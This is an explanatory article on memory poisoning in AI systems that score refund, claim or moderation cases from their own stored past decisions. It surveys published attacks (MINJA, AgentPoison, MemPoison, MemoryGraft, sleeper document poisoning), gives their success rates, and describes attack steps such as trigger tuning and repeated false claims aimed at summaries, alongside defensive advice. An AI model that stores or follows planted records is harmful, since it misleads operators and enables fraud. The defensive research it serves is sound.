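# Poisoned decision memory: how one malicious record biases later scoring, and how to trace it, remove it and rebuild

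## How a system that scores from its own past decisions works

Some automated systems that handle refund requests, insurance claims, credit limits or reported posts use their past decisions to help score new cases. They keep those decisions in a store called the decision memory. Each entry, a decision record, contains the facts of one case, its score or verdict (the recorded outcome), the reason, and where the record came from. When a new case comes in, the system looks up the most similar old ones and uses them to help reach a verdict. The new verdict is then added to the store and can influence later ones.

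Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, study a simple version of such a system, in which a language model at a refund, warranty or claims desk sees a written policy, a new request and three earlier cases. In one request, a guest in a five-night rental runs out of hot water after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not function but excludes minor inconveniences, so it does not settle whether the guest should get a refund. Without any past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six tries. An old decision could easily tip the result of a request like this, whether or not that decision was made honestly.

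### One cycle, from request to stored record

The request arrives as text. An embedding model, a neural network trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, converts it into a list of numbers called its embedding. The system already holds an embedding for every stored record. To compare the new request's vector q with a record's vector r, it usually computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

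$$\cos(q,r)=\frac{q\cdot r}{\|q\|\,\|r\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and each length is 5, so the value is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

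The system then keeps the k records most similar to the new case, a step called top-k retrieval. Yao and colleagues use three. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a content-moderation system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, which uses sixteen from a library of 40,000 cases. Comparing a new case with every record takes too long in a large store, so CaseLaw runs an approximate search over a prebuilt index, which can occasionally miss a similar record. Other designs add keyword matching. The simplest pipeline in *Decision Context* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their earlier runs, combines a keyword score with cosine similarity. All of these measures only approximate relevance. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, call embedding distance a reasonable proxy for it and add a separate step to check whether each retrieved case really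 applies.

The text a system embeds affects which past records it retrieves. CaseLaw embeds the content of the post and does not use the label in the search. The facts therefore determine whether a record is retrieved, and the recorded outcome then determines which way it shifts the new decision. A demonstration by the graph-database company Neo4j embeds the reasoning text of each decision instead, so the wording of the stored reason also affects when a record is retrieved.

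Next, the system places the retrieved records in the model's prompt beside the written policy. Fetching text when it is needed and giving it to a model is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets the model use material it did not learn in training. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memento* that most RAG systems search a static body of documents. With a decision memory, by contrast, the system keeps adding its own output to the material it searches.

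After the model scores a case, the system saves the case and the score to its decision memory. Neo4j demonstrates the whole loop with a request to raise a customer's credit limit by $25,000. The agent (a language model that can call software tools) looks up the customer and earlier decisions about her, searches for similar cases, fetches the policy and recommends refusal or senior review. It also has a tool for recording a new decision with its embedding, so that later searches can find it.

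CaseLaw makes the final decision by a vote among the retrieved cases, without the language model. Each case whose similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case counts as one vote for its stored label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human.

### The refund desk: a running example

A small invented example makes it possible to follow one bad record through such a system with actual numbers. A refund desk holds 10,000 decision records and retrieves three for each request. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the desk pays any request that scores 50 or more. As a stand-in for the language model, the score is half the model's own reading of the policy, P, plus half the mean of the three retrieved scores:

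$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}P+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3}$$

The request is a close call, with a policy reading of 55, and the desk would pay it on the policy alone. But the three nearest records, all honest, have scores of 30, 20 and 25, which average 25. Averaging that with the policy reading gives 27.5 + 12.5 = 40, so the desk refuses the request. This is the clean score, meaning the score the desk gives when nobody has tampered with its memory.

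The formula is a simplification that a reader can check by hand. A real language model reads the records and the policy as text and produces a verdict, with no explicit weight for either. The weight also varies between models. Yao and colleagues found that verdicts shifted toward the recorded outcomes in four of the seven models they tested, but they detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest of the Claude and GPT models in the study. The facts of the old cases had a separate effect on verdicts, which the formula ignores. Giving the memory half the weight is therefore too much for some models and too little for a voting system like CaseLaw.

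### Why operators want a decision memory

The idea of reusing past decisions is decades older than language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a financial consultant with a difficult credit decision, who recalls a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. They describe a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar cases, reuse what they contain, revise the proposed solution, and retain the result. The system learns as a by-product, because each solved case becomes available for the next problem.

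Zhou and colleagues carry the cycle over to a language model whose weights never change. Their agent, Memento, keeps a growing bank M of past cases, and they write the probability that it takes action a in situation s as

$$\pi(a\mid s,M)=\sum_{c\in M}\mu(c\mid s,M)\;p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s,c)$$

where μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and the second factor is the probability that the model takes action a with that case in view. Everything the agent learns after deployment sits in the bank and in the retrieval rule. The expression also gives a compact account of what a harmful record needs: a fair chance of retrieval, and an effect on the model once retrieved. If either factor is near zero, the record does little. As for the benefit, the case bank added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those the agent had met before.

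Learning without retraining is especially useful when policies keep changing. Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which received new labels under a revised policy. Once the library carried the new labels, average precision (the share of posts given a label that deserved it) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. The precision of a fine-tuned model, one whose weights the researchers had trained for the task, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The downside of learning from a library is that anyone who can edit it can change how the system judges.

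Operators also want similar cases to get similar decisions. In *What are decision traces in a context graph?*, Stegeman describes a refund agent that finds an earlier decision on a matching request and gives the same answer. He adds that several agents can share one store and build on each other's decisions. He was writing for Neo4j, which sells a product of this kind, but Chen and Zhang provide independent evidence that precedents help where written rules are vague. They compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on guidelines, across three Reddit communities and two demographic groups. In four of the five groups, language models working from past cases matched the group's own judgments more often, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points.

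Those gains appeared only when the chosen precedents were binding, so that the final decision followed directly from them. Chen and Zhang assume outright that earlier judgments are a reliable source of truth. A falsified record would exploit the same trust in past decisions that produced the gains, and an operator cannot remove that trust without losing the gains.

The benefit is less certain for the newest models. Yao and colleagues had human annotators judge a sample of their close calls, then compared the models' verdicts with and without retrieved cases. Retrieving cases with correct outcomes lowered agreement with the annotators by 19.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The sample was only a few dozen requests, and the policy did not directly decide most of them, so the result is weak evidence against decision memories in general. It does suggest that an operator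 should measure whether the memory helps before spending much effort on defending it.

In Aamodt and Plaza's account of the classic cycle, the revise step tests a solution before the system keeps it, either in the real world or by asking a teacher. Memento stores a reward from its environment with each case. A modern refund desk rarely gets an equivalent signal, because a customer who received money in error has little reason to complain. The recorded outcome may then be only what the system decided at the time. The recorded reason is not much more reliable. *Agentic Context Management* (2026), a paper on how agents store and manage context, notes that recorded rationales are often justifications composed after the fact.

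### The log, the records and the index

People who run these systems often use "the memory" to mean three different things, and the difference matters when someone has to repair one of them.

The log is the history of each decision, including the request, the records the model was given, the score it produced and any later change by an employee. The records are the cases currently in use, with all corrections applied. The index is a search structure that software builds from the records so that it can find similar ones quickly. Suppose an employee at the refund desk discovers that a score of 80 was a typing error for 20. The log should contain both the original entry and the correction, while the records should contain one case with a score of 20. The case's vector doesn't change, because the facts of the case are the same. But if the index stores its own copy of the score, the model will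 keep receiving 80 until someone refreshes that copy.

Several recent designs explicitly derive an agent's working memory from a log. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) describes a system that treats the log as the source of truth and computes the working state by replaying it from the start. He calls the usual similarity-searched memory a lossy projection, meaning a derived copy with information missing. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory design for coding agents, allows embeddings and indexes only as derived views of the event store, never as the source of truth. In *PROJECTMEM* (2026), also built for coding agents, after every write the software regenerates the summary that the agent reads, and it can rebuild that summary from the log at any time. The log is an ordinary text file that someone could edit by hand, a weakness that hash chains and similar proofs address.

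A desk that keeps only a vector database has merged the three. Deleting a faulty entry from it also deletes the evidence, so nobody can later work out which decisions the entry influenced.

### What makes a poisoned store different, and who can write to it

A poisoned entry is a record that someone planted or falsified to change later decisions. Two better-known attacks resemble it. In a prompt injection, the attacker gives a model text that it treats as an instruction; if the system saves nothing, the effect ends with the session. In training-data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. The damage ends up in the model's weights, so no one can remove it by deleting a single entry. The 2025 list of main risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning,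 and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, reproduce the list.

A poisoned decision record affects scoring only when a similar case arrives, which may be weeks later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with persistent state, observes that such an entry can take effect after the attacker's session has ended, and that filtering the current prompt does not repair the damage because the entry is already stored. The record need not contain an instruction. A false refund case with a high score looks like any other refund case, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands will miss it. The model's weights are unchanged, however, and an operator who identifies the record can delete it from the database, which is easier than repairing a corrupted weight.

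The categories can also be stages of a single attack. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how researchers at Cisco got a malicious software package to write into the persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user only had to approve one routine installation for the attack to influence the agent in later sessions and other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

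Whether any of this threatens a desk depends on its write channels, the routes by which content becomes a stored record. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, list direct instructions from users, automatic summaries of conversations, material an agent observes while working, and memory shared between agents. At the refund desk, a customer writes the description that becomes the facts of the case. The author of an attached receipt or a linked web page may supply some of those facts without contacting the desk. An employee with database access can alter a recorded outcome directly. If a second agent, such as one for warranty claims, shares the store, its decisions appear as precedents for refunds, including any that someone tricked it into making.

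## How a malicious entry gets into the store

An attacker who wants the refund desk to pay weak hot-water claims needs to get a false precedent into its decision memory. Few attackers can edit the database directly. The other write channels require less access because the desk's own software writes the record, and the attacker only has to supply text that ends up in it.

Storage comes before the two conditions already described, retrieval and an effect on the verdict, so the chance that an attempt works is a product of three factors:

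$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{outcome changed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Researchers have measured these factors separately, but their terminology is inconsistent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" to mean the share of attempts that reached the agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for the share of later requests that the attack misdirected. A 70% rate in one paper may therefore represent a much smaller threat than the same rate in the other.

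### Four channels and six attacks

Dash and colleagues sort write channels by what starts the write and what determines its content. In an explicit write, the agent follows an instruction in some text to save something, and saves exactly that. In a policy-driven write, the system prompt contains a standing instruction to keep useful information, and the model selects what qualifies. In a compaction write, the software summarizes a session when it ends or grows too long. In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a finished task into reusable steps.

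Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack on these channels. Each case hides malicious text in something the agent reads during a task, such as a file or an email. The researchers then check whether the text is in the agent's memory and make a related request in a new session to see whether the agent acts on it. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

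| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored × acted on once stored = both | HERMES: stored × acted on once stored = both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An order to remember something | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Conditional command | An order that takes effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Compaction poisoning | A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
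| Policy-conformant fact | A false fact that looks worth keeping | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
| False precedent | An invented account of a past success | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Skill insertion | A task with a harmful step that becomes a procedure | Has no such channel | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

Since both agents used the same model, the gap between them comes from their design. HERMES saves more freely than OpenClaw and starts compacting at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. A decision memory that retrieves old cases for each new case is closer to HERMES in this respect.

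The percentages could be quite different with another model. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers also put the malicious text in a block labelled as external data instead of having the agent fetch it, which may have made those attacks harder. They left out attackers who can edit the database, attackers who are themselves users, and stores that several users share, all of which a refund desk has to worry about.

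### Writing to the database directly

An attacker with write access to the database can choose an entry's facts, recorded outcome and reason, and the entry is certain to be stored. The attacker might be an employee or someone with a stolen password. A bulk import from a compromised supplier would have the same effect.

AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes the attacker has database access. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the attacker plants records that pair a chosen piece of text, the trigger, with a harmful output. Later requests that contain the trigger retrieve those records. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the attack to work through conversation and tried it on a personal assistant. The attack misdirected 72% of requests containing the trigger when the store kept text word for word, and 2% when the text first passed through Mem0, a memory system that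 extracts and rewrites facts before saving them. An attacker with database access can skip this rewriting.

### Getting the system to write the false record

Dong and colleagues designed their attack, MINJA, for someone with only an ordinary user account, but it requires either a memory that users share or access to another user's account. For example, an attacker might want a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and appends a false note that A's data is now stored under B. The agent copies this claim into its reasoning and looks up B, and the system saves the question together with the reasoning.

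That record still contains a suspicious note, so the attacker repeats the process with a slightly shorter note each time. The agent retrieves the earlier poisoned records as examples, which make up for the missing words. By the end, the agent produces the false redirection in response to an ordinary question. The final record is likely to be retrieved because its question closely matches what a real user would ask.

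The researchers tested this attack on shopping, medical and question-answering agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 honest ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a poisoned record, and the agents followed the false redirection in 76.8% of later requests about the victim. The redirection rate ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

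These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old and the stores began either empty or with four honest records. Dong and colleagues also found that more honest traffic could weaken the attack. When they raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the hospital database MIMIC-III, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent.

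A similar approach could work at the refund desk. The desk saves every case, so the attacker only needs a high recorded outcome, which one claim with convincing forged evidence might get. The approved claim would then be a precedent for a second claim with weaker evidence, and so on.

### Stores that already hold honest records

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated MINJA on a medical-records agent under slightly more realistic conditions, using one pair of patients, fifty versions of the false note and two attack queries per attempt. With an empty store, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those rates fell to 6.67% and 0% when the store already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim.

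For GPT-4o-mini, the cause was mainly retrieval. The agent retrieved only three records, and the honest records about the same patient resembled the new question more closely than the poisoned ones did. The share of attempts in which a poisoned record reached the prompt dropped from 100% to 26.67%. Llama stored the poisoned records but still answered correctly. Its reported "injection success rate" of 99.95% measures acceptance into the store, so it can't be compared with the GPT-4o-mini figure.

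The attack became more successful again as the agent retrieved more records. With three, five and ten records, the success rate was 6%, 20% and 38% on GPT-4o-mini, and 0%, 13.33% and 27.27% on Llama. Retrieving ten records is rather artificial, since six honest records and four attack queries make ten, so the agent could see practically the whole store.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way. That seems too optimistic, because the size of the store matters less than the number of honest records close to the targeted case. The refund desk has 10,000 records, but perhaps only two are about hot water. An attacker who can choose the type of claim will look for one with few honest records. The study also used edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, so its results are weaker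 evidence about systems that search by embedding.

### Stores that select what to keep

Many newer systems use a language model to pick out what seems important in an interaction, split it into separate facts and rewrite them before saving. Wang and colleagues tested three such systems, Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem, each already holding 2,000 honest entries. MINJA did badly on Mem0, which stored 17% of the attempts against a personal agent, 17% against a medical agent and 53% against a financial agent. The attack changed only 3%, 3% and 14% of the agents' later answers. The extraction step tended to discard parts of MINJA's chain of reasoning or scatter them across several entries. A-Mem offered less protection, with 11% to 26% of answers changed.

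The researchers then built an attack for these conditions, also called MemPoison. It uses a trigger that resembles a proper name, because language models usually keep names unchanged when they rewrite a text. A single sentence ties the name to the malicious claim so that the extractor keeps them together. The attacker also tunes the name on a local embedding model until the embeddings of texts containing it are close together and far from those of ordinary texts. On Mem0, between 94% and 98% of attempts were stored intact, the poisoned entry came first in 94% to 98% of searches, and 91% to 95% of final answers followed it. The retrieval rate stayed above 95% when the number of honest entries increased from 1,000 to 7,000.

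The record affects a later request only if that request contains the trigger. An honest guest at the refund desk would never type it, so most customers' claims would be unaffected. But someone filing a series of fraudulent claims also writes the later requests, and could mention the same invented boiler brand in each.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, which MPBench calls HERMES, through its normal chat interface. The attack changed every tested answer with Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2.5, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude stored only 20% of the attempts. In a separate test, where other software wrote the memory and Claude only answered from it, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Because Claude usually kept the poison out of memory but usually followed it once it was there, an operator should find out which model writes the memory as well as which one does the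 scoring.

### Documents and web pages

An attacker can also plant a false entry without having an account. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides text in a document and waits for a user to give it to an assistant, which then saves a false memory about the user that affects a later conversation. To find wording that worked across many documents, the researchers had one language model propose templates and another explain why the unsuccessful ones failed.

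The researchers tested the result on 700 pairs of documents and malicious goals, using six models from 2026. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false preferences and beliefs in 64.2% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 99.8%. Memories meant to change how the assistant used its tools were harder to plant, with rates from 6.5% for Claude to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. Using a separate memory manager lowered the rate for every model. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result for Claude, but the attacks were different, and neither way of managing memory is safe by default.

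To test the later stages, the team put planted memories among harmless ones and started new sessions. The system retrieved the planted memory for 90% to 98% of requests related to its topic and 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. Once a related memory was in the prompt, it affected 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of tasks involving tools. The paper's abstract highlights the 60% to 89% range, which excludes attempts that failed at an earlier stage. Across all stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of related tool tasks.

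The related cases are the ones that matter for a decision memory, because it retrieves records by similarity. But a desk saves verdicts, not a user's preferences as a personal assistant does, so hidden text in a receipt would have to alter the facts, score or reason that the desk records. How easily it could do so would partly depend on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude's or Gemini's setup.

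### Planted examples of successful work

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that plants false experiences, which are closer to decision records than user preferences are. The target was a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running GPT-4o, that looks up past successes and imitates them. The attacker gives the agent a file that looks like project documentation and contains code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory of 100 sound examples and 10 harmful ones. The harmful examples describe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, and are labeled as safe.

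Over twelve test requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were harmful. Harmful records made up 9.1% of the store, so they appeared about five times as often as they would by chance. The agent combined the top results of a keyword search and an embedding search, so a record needed to rank high in only one of them.

Srivastava and He tested only retrieval. They did not measure how often an agent would accept the file or whether the harmful examples changed its work. They also wrote the test requests and supplied the honest records, so they did not test the attack against a store built up through normal use. MPBench's false-precedent class provides some of the missing data. HERMES stored 73.3% of the invented successes and acted on 35.5% of those, while OpenClaw stored 31.7% and acted on 11.7% of those.

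### Summaries and procedures

A summarising step gives rejected or unimportant text another chance to enter the store. According to Dash and colleagues, models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance when they condense a session. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a false claim in different words in several places. The attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger the summary while the claim is still in the model's context. If the refund desk summarised recent cases into guidance each night, a dozen similar claims from different accounts might look like an established practice.

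Procedures are riskier because the agent follows them directly. HERMES revises its procedures as it uses them and counts any step that ran without an error as validated, so a harmful step that works becomes harder to remove. Later summarising may not remove a malicious entry. Wang and colleagues planted an entry, then ran forty rounds of harmless dialogue with consolidation, and their attack still succeeded 92% of the time.

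### Attempts on real users

Companies have already tried to plant memories in people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that were meant to influence an assistant's memory. The companies often hid these prompts behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and some offered health or financial advice. Software for adding such buttons was freely available.

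The case shows that people with a commercial motive will use this channel, but Microsoft did not measure how many of these attempts worked, so there is no success rate to compare with the laboratory figures. Microsoft reported that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour.

Other well-known cases are demonstrations. Pulipaka and colleagues reproduced their attack in the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude (24 of 25 tests succeeded on each) and in Kimi (22 of 25). They chose these tests from attacks that had already worked, so the rates are inflated. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model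 from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a lasting "fact" for an agent. None of these cases involved a store of scored decisions, but fraudsters have an obvious reason to attack one, and a false precedent would be harder to notice than a product recommendation.

### Listing a system's write channels

An operator can start with the table below and write down, for each channel, what starts a write and who determines the content. Documentation often omits old import scripts and background summaries, so a test helps. On a test copy of the system, the operator can put a different harmless phrase into each kind of input, run a full cycle including any nightly jobs, and search the records and summaries for the phrases. If a phrase turns up somewhere unexpected, the list is missing a channel.

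| Write channel | Who can supply content | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Database, admin tools, imports and restored backups | Employees, suppliers, anyone with a stolen login | Which people and programs can add a record or change a recorded outcome? |
| The request itself | Any customer | Which of the customer's words enter the record? Does the system save every case? |
| Attachments, linked pages, emails and tool results | People who may never contact the desk | Does the model read them before it writes the facts, score or reason? |
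| Save commands | Anyone whose text reaches the model, including through a prepared link | Which tools can write to memory, and can text in a document set them off? |
| Standing instructions to keep useful information | Anyone whose text reaches the model | What does the instruction say, and which model applies it? |
| Summaries and merged records | The author of anything in the material being summarised | What starts a summary? Can outside text make it start sooner? |
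| Procedures and examples of good decisions | Anyone who can submit a task or a document | What counts as a success, and who confirms it? |
| Other agents that share the store | Their users and everyone whose documents they read | Which agents can write here, and what are their own write channels? |

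## How one stored decision changes a later score

Suppose an attacker has inserted a false precedent into the refund desk's memory. It describes a weak hot-water claim, much like the one in the running example, with a recorded outcome of 95. The record affects a later verdict only if a similar request arrives, the search returns the record, and the model uses it when judging the request.

### Reaching the top three

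Whether the search returns the planted record depends on a comparison of similarities. Let h_k(q) be the similarity between the new request q and the k-th nearest honest record. A planted record r enters the prompt if

$$\cos(q,r) > h_k(q)$$

and it then pushes the k-th honest record out. In the running example, the three honest records might have similarities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84 to the request, with scores of 30, 20 and 25. A planted record with a similarity of 0.86 gets in, and the record with the score of 25 drops out. The planted record doesn't have to be the best match.

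The size of the store does not appear in this condition. If the desk adds another 10,000 records about late parcels, the bar for a hot-water claim stays at 0.84. Only honest records close to the targeted case can raise it, as the two records about the right patient did in the tests by Sunil and colleagues. (Some systems rank records by trust as well as similarity, which adds a second hurdle.)

AgentPoison, the database attack described earlier, works with few poisoned records. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted 20 records among 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 among 700 in a medical-records agent. If the driving agent had picked three records at random, it would have drawn a poisoned one about once in 380 tries. But when a request contained the attacker's trigger, every record the agents retrieved was poisoned in 81.2%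 of tests, averaged over the three agents. With only one poisoned record, the average was still 62.0%.

The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate above 80% at a poison rate below 0.1%. The 80% matches the retrieval figure, but the attack had its final harmful effect in 62.6% of tests. The medical agent's poison rate was 0.29%, higher than the abstract's figure. Chen and colleagues tuned their trigger with full access to an embedding model, although it often worked on other embedding models.

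A simpler method can be enough when the attacker knows what the later request will look like. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested only retrieval, without a language model answering the queries. They added one document that repeated the search query to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. A search combining keywords with a simple vector method ranked that document in the top ten for all 300 queries. In a second collection, of 3,633 documents, the added document reached the top ten for 88.9% of queries.

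Partial knowledge of the query also helped. For long queries in the first collection, when five documents each contained two randomly chosen query words, at least one reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words each, at least one did so 89.5% of the time. Reaching the top three would be harder, but a person filing a series of fraudulent refund claims knows every word of the later request.

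### From retrieved to followed

A malicious record can reach the prompt without changing what the model does. In the AgentPoison tests, the medical agent retrieved only poisoned records in about 99% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 100% with Llama 3, using the same type of retriever. When it did, GPT-3.5 took the attacker's intended action 97.9% of the time, but Llama 3 did so only 21.5% of the time. *Poisoned into Action* (2026) found an even larger gap between retrieval and action in automated incident-handling workflows. The malicious text reached the model in all 60 trials, but only five trials ended in an action that violated the security rules.

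Yao and colleagues measured this second step for the kind of decision a refund desk makes. They wrote 310 requests under nine policies, paraphrased from the public policies of organizations such as Airbnb, eBay and Apple, and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. They then wrote near-copies of each request, changing a few details so that the policy called for approval in three and denial in three others. For the hot-water request, one approval case has no hot water for the whole stay, while in one denial case the hot water runs out because the guests left the tap on for an hour.

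DeepSeek saw each request beside three of these cases, with all three marked APPROVE, all three marked DENY, or no outcome shown. It approved the new request at these rates:

| Facts of the three past cases | All marked DENY | No outcome shown | All marked APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Call for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing DENY to APPROVE without changing the facts of the cases raised the approval rate by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1 points (95% interval 28.7 to 49.0). The hot-water request was approved in none of six tries when the three weak cases were marked DENY, and in six of six when they were marked APPROVE.

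The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved fewer requests when shown strong cases without outcomes than when shown weak ones without outcomes. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may detect what the new request lacks compared with the strong cases, or that the strong cases may raise its standard for approval. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The highest approval rate in the table comes from showing weak claims marked as approved, and a false precedent for a weak refund claim is this kind of record.

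### Differences between models

The same experiment on three Claude and three GPT models gave quite different results. Yao and colleagues also used a second set of near-copies, which changed only the details that made the request a close call. The table shows the results for both sets in percentage points. An asterisk means the 95% interval excluded zero.

| Model | Effect of outcomes, first set | Effect of outcomes, second set | Effect of facts, first set | Effect of facts, second set |
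|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1* | +51.9* | −23.8* | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2* | +31.3* | −22.1* | −13.3* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0* | +23.1* | −27.2* | −31.3* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0* | −40.5* |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3* | +36.4* | −19.5* | −30.3* |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8* | −25.1* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9* | −27.2* | −41.0* |

The study detected no positive effect of the recorded outcomes, on average, in Opus, Terra or Sol, but an average can hide opposite shifts that cancel out. With the second set, APPROVE outcomes raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

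The effect of the facts was negative for all six Claude and GPT models, with both sets of cases. A model unaffected by false outcomes may therefore still be affected by the stored facts. An attacker could perhaps file several hopeless claims, accept the refusals, and make the next claim look good by comparison. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Yao and colleagues hid the outcomes when they measured the effect of the facts.

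Warning the model reduced the shift but did not remove it. In a new run, DeepSeek's shift was 39.0 points without a warning. It fell to 21.8 with a system prompt warning that past decisions might contain errors and that the written criteria determine the decision, and to 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions at all. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering also reduced the shift without removing it. On a separate set of invented policies, the shift was 37.5 points with reasoning and 55.1 without.

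A planted record that closely matches its target is more likely to reach the prompt and, once there, more likely to influence the model. When the three cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the outcomes on DeepSeek fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to distinguish from zero.

Yao and colleagues then used a keyword search to choose the three cases from a store of 780. When they flipped every recorded outcome in the store, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points toward the false outcomes. The shift was 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

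These experiments changed all the retrieved outcomes at once, so they show how strongly a model responds when every retrieved precedent is false. They do not measure the effect of one bad record among accurate ones.

### One bad record among honest ones

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It tests typed decision models, which take a text and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. In most of the tests, the software retrieves similar labelled examples and adds them to the request, much as a decision memory adds past cases.

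Bodner planted mislabeled near-copies of 200 texts in the pool of examples for Jev, a model from TypeSafe. Jev classified 92.2% of the texts correctly without the planted copies, 74.0% with one copy per text, 39.3% with two and 23.5% with three.

One bad example can do much less harm when it isn't a planted near-copy of the input. In another test, Bodner showed Jev three correctly labelled examples for each of a set of easy texts and then changed the labels. One wrong label lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, two by 11.4 and three by 38.2. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it fits earlier research in which models copied the label of an example that was nearly identical to the input.

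A planted record removes an honest record from view and adds a false one. Bodner separated these effects by deleting correct examples in one condition and mislabeling them in another. Deleting them did an average of 13.1 points less damage than mislabeling them, so for most operators the false record is a bigger concern than the honest one it displaces.

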